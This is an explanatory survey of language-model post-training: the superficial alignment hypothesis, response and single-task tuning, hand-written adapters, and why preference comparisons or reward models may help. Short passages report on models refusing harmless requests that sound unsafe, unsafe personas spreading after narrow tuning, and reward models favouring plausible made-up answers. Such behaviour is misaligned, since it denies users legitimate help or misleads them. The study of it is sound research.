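The last layer can hold nearly everything the model needs for this test, but URIAL and LIMA's examples supplied little of it. The restyled model got it from the probabilities of the chat model, which had learned from human comparisons as well as demonstrations. OpenAI found something similar on TruthfulQA, where demonstrations hardly improved GPT-3's score and InstructGPT scored far higher. Comparing Meta's chat model with LIMA doesn't prove that preference data made the difference, because Meta also used far more demonstrations. But it does show that a thousand examples may not be enough even when the change is shallow.

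### Measuring tuning in bits

Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. If the program may also use the weights $\theta$ of a model, the definition becomes

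$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is program $P$ with access to the weights, whose own size doesn't count. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, no short program reaches a high score alone but a short one does so with a pretrained model.

One example is the task of answering school arithmetic questions, such as how many fruits three apples and two oranges make. Without a model, a program that gets 90% of them right would have to handle ordinary English, plan the steps and do the sums, so it would presumably be very long. A program that can call a base model might contain little more than a couple of solved problems to put in the prompt.

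The shortest program is impossible to compute in general, so the researchers looked for short ones in three ways. A program can contain a prompt, a set of training examples on which it tunes the model before use, or a small set of extra parameters. Its length is that of the Python script plus these contents. To save space, the model itself compresses any text in the program, at a cost of

$$-\log_2 \pi_\theta(\text{text}) \text{ bits}$$

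This is the loss a model minimises in pretraining, apart from the unit. An example close to what the base model would write therefore adds almost nothing to the program's length.

The programs were often tiny. On GSM8K, the untuned models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%, but a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough to bring Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, tuning on a few examples among those of medium length, and extra parameters among the longest. The LIMA and URIAL studies thus covered different parts of the same curve relating program length to performance.

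Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured instruction following with IFEval. A base version of Olmo 3 7B could reach 68.5%, while a network of the same design with random weights never exceeded 26.6%, however long the program. Pretraining therefore makes the high score possible. But reaching it took a program of about 25 million bits, or three megabytes, which is small next to the 24 terabytes of pretraining text but much larger than a prompt. For the version that had already been through post-training (all the tuning after pretraining), programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely raised the score. Post-training had shortened the necessary program by a factor of more than 1,000 on IFEval and about 500 on GSM8K.

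This framework resolves some of the dispute. Raghavendra and colleagues had taken steady improvement with more data as evidence against the hypothesis. When the definition includes a target score, such improvement is expected, because a higher target can require a longer program. A few kilobytes bring a good base model most of the way to its best score, but the last few points can take megabytes or more. For SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, the GSM8K score stopped rising only at about six gigabytes. Whether tuning counts as superficial depends on the score required, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no threshold.

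The size of the reduction from post-training is less certain. The measured lengths are upper limits, since somebody might find a shorter program. Post-training for both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 had also included data for GSM8K and for IFEval's rules, so those models had in effect been trained for the test. To check for this, the researchers added two other tasks, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The example answers in the IFEval programs also came from a larger Olmo 3 model that had learned these rules by reinforcement learning.

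For preference data, the most important limitation is that the method measures only the finished program, not the work of finding it. A six-digit lock combination contains only about 20 bits, but it is still hard to guess. Similarly, a base model might need only a little information to give answers that people like, but finding that information might take a great many human judgements.

Human judgements don't contain many bits. Each of the 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT's reward model covered at most nine answers, so it conveyed at most $\log_2 9! \approx 18.5$ bits. Together the rankings come to at most 76 kilobytes, not counting the answers, which the model wrote. That is a small fraction of the three megabytes that Olmo 3 7B needed for its best IFEval score. A short program is therefore no evidence that preference data is dispensable, because it could hold everything InstructGPT's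 labellers expressed in their rankings. IFEval also doesn't measure what the labellers were judging, because it only checks whether an answer obeys simple rules.

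## Instruction following from data that does not teach it

LIMA's training set is small, but it pairs every answer with a request and covers many kinds of task. Both features seem essential for teaching a model to follow instructions, yet when Hewitt and colleagues removed each in turn, their models still learned to answer general requests. They call this implicit instruction tuning, meaning that a change to a base model makes it follow instructions even though the method lacks something that normal instruction tuning has. The term refers to the form of the data rather than the number of examples, so tuning on a small set of normal instruction data does not count.

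The researchers used two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024. They compared each altered model with a copy of the same base model instruction-tuned on LIMA's data in the usual way. AlpacaEval's judge chose between the two models' answers, with a correction for length. The untuned Llama won 2.4% of these comparisons and the untuned OLMo won 4.7%. In the researchers' experience, models that give reasonable answers win more than 10%.

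### Training on answers alone

Response tuning removes the instructions and keeps the answers. The loss for each answer $y$ becomes

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty request. The model might train on an explanation of the moon landing, but it never sees that anybody asked for one. After this training, Llama won 43.3% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned copy and OLMo won 43.7%. Including the requests therefore helps, but most of the improvement over the base model comes without them.

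Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways the data might still have taught the connection. First, their format labels the two sides of a conversation as user and assistant, which could hint at what to do. When they used the letters A and B instead, Llama still had a win rate of 41.8%. Second, just under a tenth of LIMA's answers begin by restating the request. After GPT-4 rewrote those answers to remove the restatement, OLMo's win rate was 43.3%, almost the same as before.

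Their explanation is that a base model already knows which answer goes with which request, but gives every answer too little probability to produce it. To test this, they defined the response-ranking capability. A model has it for a pair of examples if

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) > \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

where $y$ is the answer that belongs to request $x$, and $y'$ is the answer to some other request, drawn at random. Guessing would succeed half the time. On Alpaca's data, untuned Llama ranked the right answer higher in 80.4% of cases and the instruction-tuned copy in 77.4%. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning had not improved this ability at all. Some of the failures may have little to do with relevance, since the probability of a text shrinks with every token and a short irrelevant answer can beat a long relevant one.

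A model can rank answers well and still not give them. Suppose that, after a request to explain the moon landing, a base model gives 99% of its probability to further requests and other web text, and 1% to texts that read like an assistant's answer. Within that 1%, explanations of the moon landing are a thousand times as probable as recipes for tiramisu. If training raises the 1% to 99% and leaves that ratio unchanged, the model will explain the moon landing. A change learned on empty requests may not carry over to real ones in this way, but the win rates suggest that it largely does.

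An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently found the same effect on newer base models in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. Three students rated answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The table shows the share of answers they found unacceptable from models tuned on LIMA's data.

| Base model | Untuned | Tuned on answers alone | Tuned on requests and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
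| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 13% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 99% | 17% | 14% |

The gap was wider on requests with several detailed requirements. Llama 3.1 8B met 36% of the requirements untuned, 69% after training on only the answers in Alpaca's data, and 77% after training on the pairs. One request was for exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The model trained on answers alone put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas. An and colleagues also deleted the requests from URIAL, the prompt with example answers, and the base models did about as well as with the complete prompt.

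Training on text that doesn't answer anything can still make a model more helpful. An and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 news passages that GPT-4o had tidied up and made friendlier in tone. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's helpfulness at 3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.01 for the untuned model and 3.80 for the model trained on LIMA's answers alone.

The polish from GPT-4o may have mattered a good deal. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, cut 80,000 web texts in two and trained models to continue from the first part. When the second part was the original human writing, Llama-2-7B scored 3.82 on MT-Bench, no better than its untuned score of 3.88. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote the second part, Llama-2-7B scored 5.12, and Mistral 7B rose from 3.73 to 7.29, above the 6.84 of Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. The judge was also GPT-4, which may favour its own style,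 but smaller sets written by Claude models helped Mistral too. More training on ordinary text is therefore not enough, and part of the gain probably comes from imitating the style of a tuned chatbot. As with Alpaca, a preference-tuned teacher can pass on some of the effects of that tuning, even though the data here contains no requests.

### Training on one kind of task

If response tuning works by showing the model what good answers look like, training it on answers that would suit almost no other request should fail. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with single-task tuning, in which every example belongs to one narrow task. The tasks were writing a poem from its title, a recipe from the name of a dish, a short Python program from a request, a solution to a school word problem, and a chess game from the two players' ratings.

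| Training data | Number of examples | Llama's win rate | OLMo's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models tuned on poems, recipes, programs and mathematics all gave some kind of explanation when asked how the US states got their names. The recipe model formatted its explanation as a list with hyphens, like the ingredients in its training data. The chess model produced a chess game, as it did for nearly every request. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves, which makes the opening very easy to learn.

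The model's use of the training style varied with the request. The mathematics model used its dataset's notation for requests that closely resembled school word problems. For most other requests, it copied only the ending that every solution in the dataset has, which is four hash signs and a number. The model had apparently learned to give an answer, and the kind of answer depended on the request.

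Reinforcement learning on narrow tasks has a similar effect. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems each, rewarding only correct final answers, and report that scores on IFEval also improved. DeepSeek trained a much larger base model, with 671 billion parameters, by rewarding correct solutions in mathematics, coding and logic. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that the resulting model, R1-Zero, reached a length-corrected win rate of 24.7% on AlpacaEval without having been shown how to answer open-ended requests. But that only roughly matches the score of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a far smaller model that had received preference tuning.

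### Three rules in place of training

So many kinds of training produce instruction following that the necessary change to the model might be very simple. Lin and colleagues' finding that few tokens shift doesn't settle this, because working out which tokens to change could still be hard. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program may play the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but correcting the other 5% takes great skill.

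They therefore wrote the change by hand. Their rule-based adapter gives every possible next token $w$ a score $r(w)$, and combines the scores with the probabilities of untuned Llama-2-7B:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(w) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(w)\, e^{r(w)}}{\sum_v \pi_{\text{base}}(v)\, e^{r(v)}}$$

This is a product of two distributions, one from the base model and one from the rules, rescaled to add up to one. A token needs reasonable support from both to come out on top. The scores come from three rules:

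- The token that ends the answer gets a score that rises steadily with length, reaching 6 after 100 tokens and 12 after 200.
- Every token that the answer already contains gets −1.5.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score. Some are negative, such as −4 for the angle brackets that mark turns in the conversation and −5 for "I", which base models often used to begin a needless refusal. Others, such as list markers and the exclamation mark, get +1.

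Suppose the base model is about to answer the question about the moon landing, and gives a probability of 0.6 to an angle bracket, 0.3 to "I" and 0.1 to "In". Their scores are −4, −5 and 0, so the adapter multiplies the probabilities by 0.018, 0.0067 and 1. After rescaling, they are about 0.10, 0.02 and 0.88. The model now begins with "In", and can continue with "1969". The rule for ending works the same way, and after 100 tokens it multiplies the probability of ending the answer by about 400 before rescaling.

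Llama with the three rules won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned copy, about the same share as it won after the best single-task tuning. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule for ending, 14.3% without the penalty on repetition and 16.3% without the fixed scores.

This is the best evidence that the base model already connects requests with answers, because the rules don't depend on the request. They are the same for a poem as for a tax question, so anything in the answer that fits the request must come from the base model. But the rules contain some human judgement, since the researchers adjusted them by hand on a separate set of 56 requests.

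### What the base model does not supply

The response-ranking test measures relevance, because it compares the right answer with an answer to an unrelated request. A base model could easily pass it with either the rocket story or the Apollo timetable, since both are much closer to the request than a tiramisu recipe. But people want more from an assistant than relevance. Labellers mostly choose between relevant answers, like the story and the timetable, and the test doesn't show whether a base model can make such choices.

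The example answers also show how poor a response can be and still count as following instructions. One of the single-task models produced an answer that wrongly had Georgia named after the King of Georgia and Kentucky after a Colonel James Kent. Llama with the three rules responded to the same question with general facts about the United States. Hewitt and colleagues printed three of its answers without picking the best, and they consider only the one about the rules of kickball really good.

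The model they measured against was also not very strong. A 43% win rate against a seven-billion-parameter model tuned on about 1,000 examples falls far short of matching a preference-tuned assistant. In Chen and colleagues' TruthfulQA tests, Llama 2 7B tuned on LIMA's examples did far worse than Meta's chat version, so a response-tuned model would presumably still be well behind the chat version even if it equalled its instruction-tuned copy. After further training that included demonstrations and preference-based rewards, DeepSeek's finished R1 won 87.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 24.7% for R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues changed too many things between the two models for this gap to measure the value of preferences, but it shows that narrow training had left a lot of room for improvement.

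It is harder to say where the base model learned the connection. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, notes that outsiders often can't tell what a model still needs to learn from tuning, because they don't know what was in its pretraining data. OLMo-7B-Feb2024 was pretrained without deliberately added instruction data, so ordinary web text is a plausible source.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar hidden ability, for reasoning, to particular training data. The researchers made Olmo-3-7B start its answers with two set tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. "Okay" also opens 83% of the model-written reasoning examples in Olmo 3's mid-training data.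 The researchers then repeated the mid-training on a smaller version of that data, once unchanged and once with "chicken" in place of "okay" throughout. When they started the answers with "Chicken" instead of "Okay", the model trained on the unchanged data scored 2.4% and the one trained on the edited data scored 37.2%.

So a tiny change can bring out an ability that took a lot of data to build. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, though, so the ability is sometimes missing, or at least harder to bring out. Their results concern problems with checkable answers, and it isn't clear that any fixed opening could help as much with advice or fiction.

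### When narrow tuning has broad effects

Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to assume that a base model tuned to write recipes will do nothing else, and recommend testing it for safety as if it were a general chatbot. They did not test harmful requests, but a model that has learned to answer requests in general, with no examples of refusing, may well answer harmful ones too. An and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused only 38% of unsafe requests after training on LIMA's answers alone.

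Adding refusals to the training answers helped the model refuse unsafe requests, even though the training data left out the harmful requests those refusals answered. With 500 refusals, Llama 3.1 8B refused 85% of unsafe requests, so the base model must already have had some ability to recognise them. But the tuned model also refused 29% of harmless requests that merely sounded unsafe, compared with 13% for a model trained on the same refusals paired with their requests. Training on answers alone is not a dependable way to make a model safe, since Mistral 7B trained this way refused only 41% of unsafe requests, compared with 69% when trained on pairs.

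Unwanted behaviour can also spread from one subject to another. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studied models tuned to behave badly in a narrow domain, for example by giving unsafe advice. How strongly a model learned the behaviour in that domain predicted how strongly the behaviour appeared in a second one, and this relationship was much the same across model families and sizes. When training changed all of a model's layers, adjusting the usual settings generally could not limit the spread without also limiting what the model learned in the first domain. Training only the last three layers sometimes limited the spread without limiting that learning.

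Narrow tuning can also damage instruction following that a model already has. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes tuning three instruction-tuned models on 9,600 factual questions with answers of about 30 tokens. The models' usual answers to general instructions averaged about 340 tokens. After tuning, they tended to answer other requests tersely and ignore instructions about format. On one set of reasoning tasks, the share of answers that the marking program could not read rose from 6% to 45%. This seems to conflict with the result for the poetry model, which didn't answer everything in verse. The difference may be because a factual question looks much more like an ordinary request than a poem's title does. The mathematics model similarly kept to its training style mainly when the request resembled its training data.

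## Why comparisons might teach what example answers cannot

A base model needs very little tuning to give relevant answers, but labellers mostly choose between answers that are already relevant. Researchers have suggested several reasons why comparisons might teach a model which of these answers is better more effectively than demonstrations do. People may be better at judging answers than at writing them. A model trained to imitate demonstrations copies the weak ones along with the good ones. It may also learn to make up facts, and demonstrations never show it which of its own answers are bad.

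### Judging and writing

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the models of that name, argues that people give better comparisons than demonstrations. Labellers vary in how well they write, and a model that imitates all of them learns the poor answers too. At best, it writes as well as the most skilled labeller. Labellers probably vary less when they compare two answers, and they can recognise an answer that is better than any they could write. For example, a labeller who has never talked to small children might write a dull explanation of the moon landing, but still see that a six-year-old would prefer a story about a rocket to a timetable of the Apollo missions.

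The report's main evidence is a check of 180 examples, in which Meta's team compared answers written by people with answers from a model tuned on such demonstrations. The model's answers were often just as good. The team stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and put more effort into comparisons, eventually collecting more than 1.4 million.

The check shows that more demonstrations of the same quality would have taught the model little, but not that comparisons teach more. To test that, Meta would have had to give the same labellers equal time to write answers and to judge them, then train a model on each set of data. *Llama 2* also reports that the worst answers gradually disappeared during RLHF, but it measures this with reward model scores, which RLHF is designed to raise.

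Comparisons are also much less reliable when the answers are close. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted labellers' choices 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time, barely better than chance, when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Labellers also agreed with one another more when the answers differed more. Comparisons are therefore good for rejecting bad answers but not for choosing between two good ones.

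Judging can be slow, too. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped develop PPO, discussed WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web, on the podcast Talk RL. He said a labeller might spend half an hour comparing two answers, and the training used only one bit of information from the comparison. The labellers also rated qualities such as coherence and accuracy, but these ratings hardly helped. Many of the labellers knew nothing about the topics, and Schulman thought they would have found it very hard to judge the answers without the citations that WebGPT supplied. He worried less about random disagreement, which a larger dataset can make up for, than about shared biases, such as a preference for long answers.

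Sharma and colleagues suggest that human comparisons may succeed because labellers who are not motivated to write long, insightful answers still prefer them when somebody else has written them. If so, RLHF partly makes up for poor demonstrations, and better demonstrations would reduce its advantage. Sharma and colleagues also note that language models are often better at answering a request than at judging answers to it, so the case for using comparisons may be weaker when a model makes them.

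### Copying a mixture or tilting it

Suppose that 60% of the demonstrations for some kind of request are good and 40% are mediocre. A model that imitates them perfectly will give a good answer 60% of the time. Preference tuning can start from this model and multiply the probability of each answer by a factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, before rescaling. If good answers have a reward that is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the share of good answers becomes

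$$\frac{0.6\,e^{1/0.5}}{0.6\,e^{1/0.5}+0.4}\approx\frac{4.43}{4.83}\approx 92\%$$

The share of mediocre answers falls from 40% to 8%, even though nobody has written a better answer.

Imitation can achieve much the same if a judge first picks out the good answers. Meta used this method, called rejection sampling, in the earlier rounds of Llama 2's RLHF. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the model then trained on it with the ordinary imitation loss. If the judge always recognises a good answer, the best of three samples from the 60% model will be good $1-0.4^3$, or about 94%, of the time. The improvement comes from the judge's selection, so it doesn't require a special loss.

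A reward model has an advantage over single verdicts when the judges are unreliable. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller picks the good answer over the bad one only 73% of the time when their rewards differ by 1. Keeping the winner of each pair would then raise the share of good answers from 60% to just 71%. A reward model fitted to many such choices can average out the errors and estimate the reward difference, and the tilt to 92% uses that estimate.

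However, tilting only works on answers the model already gives. If 1% of its answers were good instead of 60%, the same calculation would raise the share to only 7%. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between demonstrations from outside the model, which can introduce behaviour it would not reliably produce, and training on a fixed set of preference pairs, which usually adjusts behaviour it can already produce.

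Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked by true reward. A strong teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and a weak student's on the 40th. The researchers trained one model to imitate 500,000 of the teacher's answers. To get a second model, they fitted a reward to 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers and calculated the best tilted model, with $\beta = 0.1$. Imitation gave the higher average reward, because the student's pairs contained almost no answers as good as the teacher's. A smaller $\beta$ would have tilted the student further, but towards answers for which the learned reward was inaccurate.

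The result could reverse if the student sometimes gave better answers than the teacher. Llama 2 was closer to that situation, because its own answers were often as good as those people had written. The choice of measure also matters, because one disastrous answer can lower the average reward a lot but loses only one comparison in a win rate. Imitation's wider spread of answers may therefore look worse by average reward than by win rate.

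### Facts the model does not know

A demonstration may contain a fact that the model never learned in pretraining. Schulman argued in a 2023 talk that imitating such answers teaches a model to make things up, or hallucinate. Goldberg (2023) sets out the argument in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

Suppose a demonstration states where a little-known Apollo engineer was born. If the model has already learned this fact, training on the demonstration teaches it to use what it has learned. If it hasn't, it may memorise this one birthplace, which is harmless but not much use, or it may learn to name a plausible town whenever someone asks about a birthplace. Demonstrations that say "I don't know" can instead teach a model to withhold answers it has learned. The labeller can't tell which facts the model has learned. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own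 answers, and invented ones should earn low rewards because they are usually wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues had the same worry about training small models on ChatGPT's answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They asked the model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then tuned copies of the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions.

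The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, but their accuracy on the test questions fell steadily as they learned the unknown ones. Test accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each tenth of the training set made up of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for each tenth made up of known facts it had learned. After 50 passes over unknown facts alone, a model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions it had reliably answered before tuning.

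The damage came late in training, though. When the researchers stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes, removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference. Llama 2's instruction tuning took only two passes, so many developers may stop before this becomes a serious problem.

Later work suggests that this damage has a different cause from the one Schulman proposed. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught models invented facts about places. The models began to make mistakes about real cities when the invented places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", but forgot almost nothing when the names were random codes, even after a million new facts. If tuning simply taught a habit of guessing, the names shouldn't matter. Instead, the new facts seem to interfere with the model's stored knowledge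 of similar things.

Kaplan and colleagues also greatly reduced the damage without preference data by adding a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model, similar to the KL penalty in RLHF. Ordinary tuning on a mixture of known and unknown facts lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. With the penalty, the drop was about two points, and the models still learned almost as many new facts. The penalty also helped with Alpaca's instruction data, where it reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7 and slightly raised the AlpacaEval win rate.

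These experiments don't settle the whole argument, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions that the model could answer before tuning, while Schulman was also concerned with questions it could never answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that when tuned models face an unfamiliar question, their answers resemble the ones they saw in training for other unfamiliar questions. That supports Schulman's account, but it also suggests a remedy that uses only imitation. A developer can test which facts the model knows, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and write "I don't know" as the demonstration for the rest. This requires an answer key but no human ratings.

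Reinforcement learning, meanwhile, discourages guessing only if the reward does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −3. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering pays on average when

$$p - 3(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 75\%$$

If a wrong answer also earned 0, a model would never lose reward by guessing. *TruthRL* (2025) notes that rewarding only correct answers can make a model much more accurate but doesn't prevent hallucination. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline a question, even one that has no answer.

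Another weakness of human comparisons is that a labeller may not notice a made-up fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) warns that training against a reward model may favour answers that merely sound plausible. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) changed DPO to use labels marking each answer as factual or not. They swapped the two answers when the preferred one was less factual, and gave more weight to pairs in which only one was factual. On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, their method lowered the hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%. Comparisons can therefore teach a model to be truthful, but only if factual accuracy helps determine which answer is preferred.

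Readers of Goldberg's post raised a counterexample from OpenAI's data. In the InstructGPT paper, the demonstration-tuned model made up information less often than the models trained with reinforcement learning, although one reader replied that this was true only at the largest model size. That measure covered requests where the answer should come from a supplied text, whereas the fabrication argument is about answers from memory. TruthfulQA is more relevant to that argument, and reinforcement learning improved InstructGPT's results on it far more than demonstrations did.

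### Learning from its own mistakes

Imitation lowers the probability of everything the demonstration didn't contain, whether good or bad. If a labeller wrote that astronauts flew to the Moon in a "rocket", both "spaceship" and "submarine" become less probable at that point. A comparison between two of the model's own answers can penalise only "submarine".

Goldberg gives a theoretical version of this argument. A teacher who supplies only correct examples can mislead a learner by leaving out important cases. If every demonstration of a simple explanation happens to be a story, a model may learn to tell stories to everybody, and nothing in the data will correct it. If the model can produce its own answers and receive honest judgments of them, somebody will eventually reject a story it gives in response to a question about tax law.

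A model's own answers are not automatically useful as negative examples. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), for example, creates preference pairs from demonstrations by treating each demonstration as the winner and an answer from the current model as the loser, without anyone judging either. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) analysed a version with a linear loss, which raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. On average, this version's updates are identical to those of ordinary instruction tuning.

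The reason is that the rejected answers' contribution averages to zero, just as a model's updates would if it trained on its own unfiltered answers to the same prompts. SPIN's linear form pushes down the probability of good and bad answers alike, in proportion to how often the model gives them, and the effects cancel out. The proof requires no special assumptions about the model, but it doesn't cover SPIN with a logistic loss like DPO's, which weights pairs unequally. Still, it shows that the model's mistakes become informative only when something distinguishes them from its good answers.

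### Whether a reward model can add anything

Swamy and colleagues raise a similar doubt about RLHF. In its last step, the reward model scores new answers that no person has judged, so the scores contain no new human judgement. This is an application of the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any. DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, should therefore do at least as well as training through a reward model. The argument concerns only how a developer uses the comparisons, which may still contain information that demonstrations lack.

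The researchers then proved that, under two ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and optimising against it produces the same model as fitting the language model directly. They treat a language model as a reward model, with each answer's log-probability as its reward. The conditions are that the separate reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the language model, and that training always finds the best solution. This basic version of the proof replaces the KL penalty with a term that favours varied answers.

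A second theorem restores the KL penalty and shows that RLHF and DPO are equivalent, provided that the language model can also represent the best solutions. Both theorems hold however few comparisons there are and however badly they cover the possible answers. The proofs rely on the fact that both procedures fit the same comparisons with the same formula, so they arrive at the same reward. Reinforcement learning then only converts that reward back into the language model that the reward already describes.

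In practice, the results differed. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 comparisons. They applied DPO directly to the comparisons. They also trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same instruction-tuned model. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers used DPO to train the language model on the best and worst. Using DPO both times ruled out the training algorithm as the cause of the difference.

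GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the summaries from the version with the reward model. That version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether the researchers used all the comparisons or only a fraction of them. The reward model could even improve a model already trained with DPO on the same comparisons. The researchers then tested several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
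|---|---|---|
| More training steps | Gave DPO a second pass over the comparisons | The version with the reward model still did better |
| DPO strays too far from the starting model | Used the same penalty in both versions | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make a good solution easier to find | Nearly tripled the training set by adding more posts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Took all the compared summaries from one model | The reward model still improved the DPO-tuned model |
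| Reward models generalise better | Tested them on held-out comparisons and on new summaries | They did better on both, but this doesn't explain why |

### A simple judge and a complex writer

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that a good answer is harder to produce than to recognise. You can check a route through a maze by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk through the maze you have to know which way to turn at every point. Similarly, a judge of summaries may only need to check that the main point is there, while the writer has to choose every word.

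DPO has to learn the harder of these two tasks. The reward implied by a language model is a sum over tokens, and each token's probability has to reflect everything that could follow it. A separate reward model gives the finished answer a single score. In principle it could represent an equally complicated function, but neural networks often need fewer examples to learn simple ones. Training the reward model can therefore find a simple scoring function that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among language models that are optimal for some simple scoring function. The researchers prove that, if the language model can represent the relevant solutions, this two-step method gives the best fit to the comparisons within that smaller set.

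This fits with the data processing inequality, because the reward model adds no information about what people prefer. In effect, it adds the assumption that their preferences follow a fairly simple rule. If that assumption is right, fewer comparisons are enough. With unlimited comparisons, DPO should do as well as training with a reward model, although the summarisation data were too limited to show this.

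Two experiments tested whether the advantage disappears when judging is no easier than writing. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries, which require little planning, and the reward model improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the other, the reward was the ROUGE-L overlap with a particular human-written summary. To judge by that standard, a reward model would need access to the human summary for each post, and a model with that access could copy the summary. The reward model brought no improvement in this experiment, though a second pass of ordinary DPO still raised the score slightly. In another experiment, a reward model much smaller than the writer picked the best summary about as well as one the same size as the writer, which supports the idea that judging ordinary summaries is simple.

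The results matched the explanation's predictions in both cases, but the evidence is limited to fairly small models and one kind of task. The results could also have other causes. Two words may leave little room for improvement, and a reward model may be bad at predicting the overlap with a text it can't see. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

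### What this predicts for open-ended tasks

A reward model should often be useful for open-ended requests, because the answers are long and people can often recognise a good one from a few features. An explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old should be true, stay on the subject and use short words. Countless texts do that, but the model has to produce one of them token by token. Using a reward model should therefore have a large advantage over training directly on comparisons for stories and advice, and a small one for one-word answers such as the capital of France. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to be larger still for long conversations and for tasks in which a model takes many actions.

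The prediction is less encouraging when a good judge needs as much knowledge as a good writer. To tell whether an answer names the right astronaut as the first on the Moon, a judge has to know the history. If labellers don't check, the simplest rule that fits their choices may be to prefer long, confident answers. A preference for simple judges would then help the model learn that wrong rule efficiently. Meta took one precaution against this by building Llama 2's reward models from its chat models, so that both would have the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge might give higher scores to made-up answers.

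People's tastes can also conflict in ways that no single reward can represent. Suppose three labellers compare a story, a timetable and a poem about the moon landing. One ranks them in that order, the second prefers the timetable, then the poem, then the story, and the third prefers the poem, then the story, then the timetable. By two votes to one, the story beats the timetable, the timetable beats the poem and the poem beats the story. Fitted to these votes, the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three the same reward. Swamy and colleagues suggest using models that compare pairs of answers directly, without scoring each answer separately.

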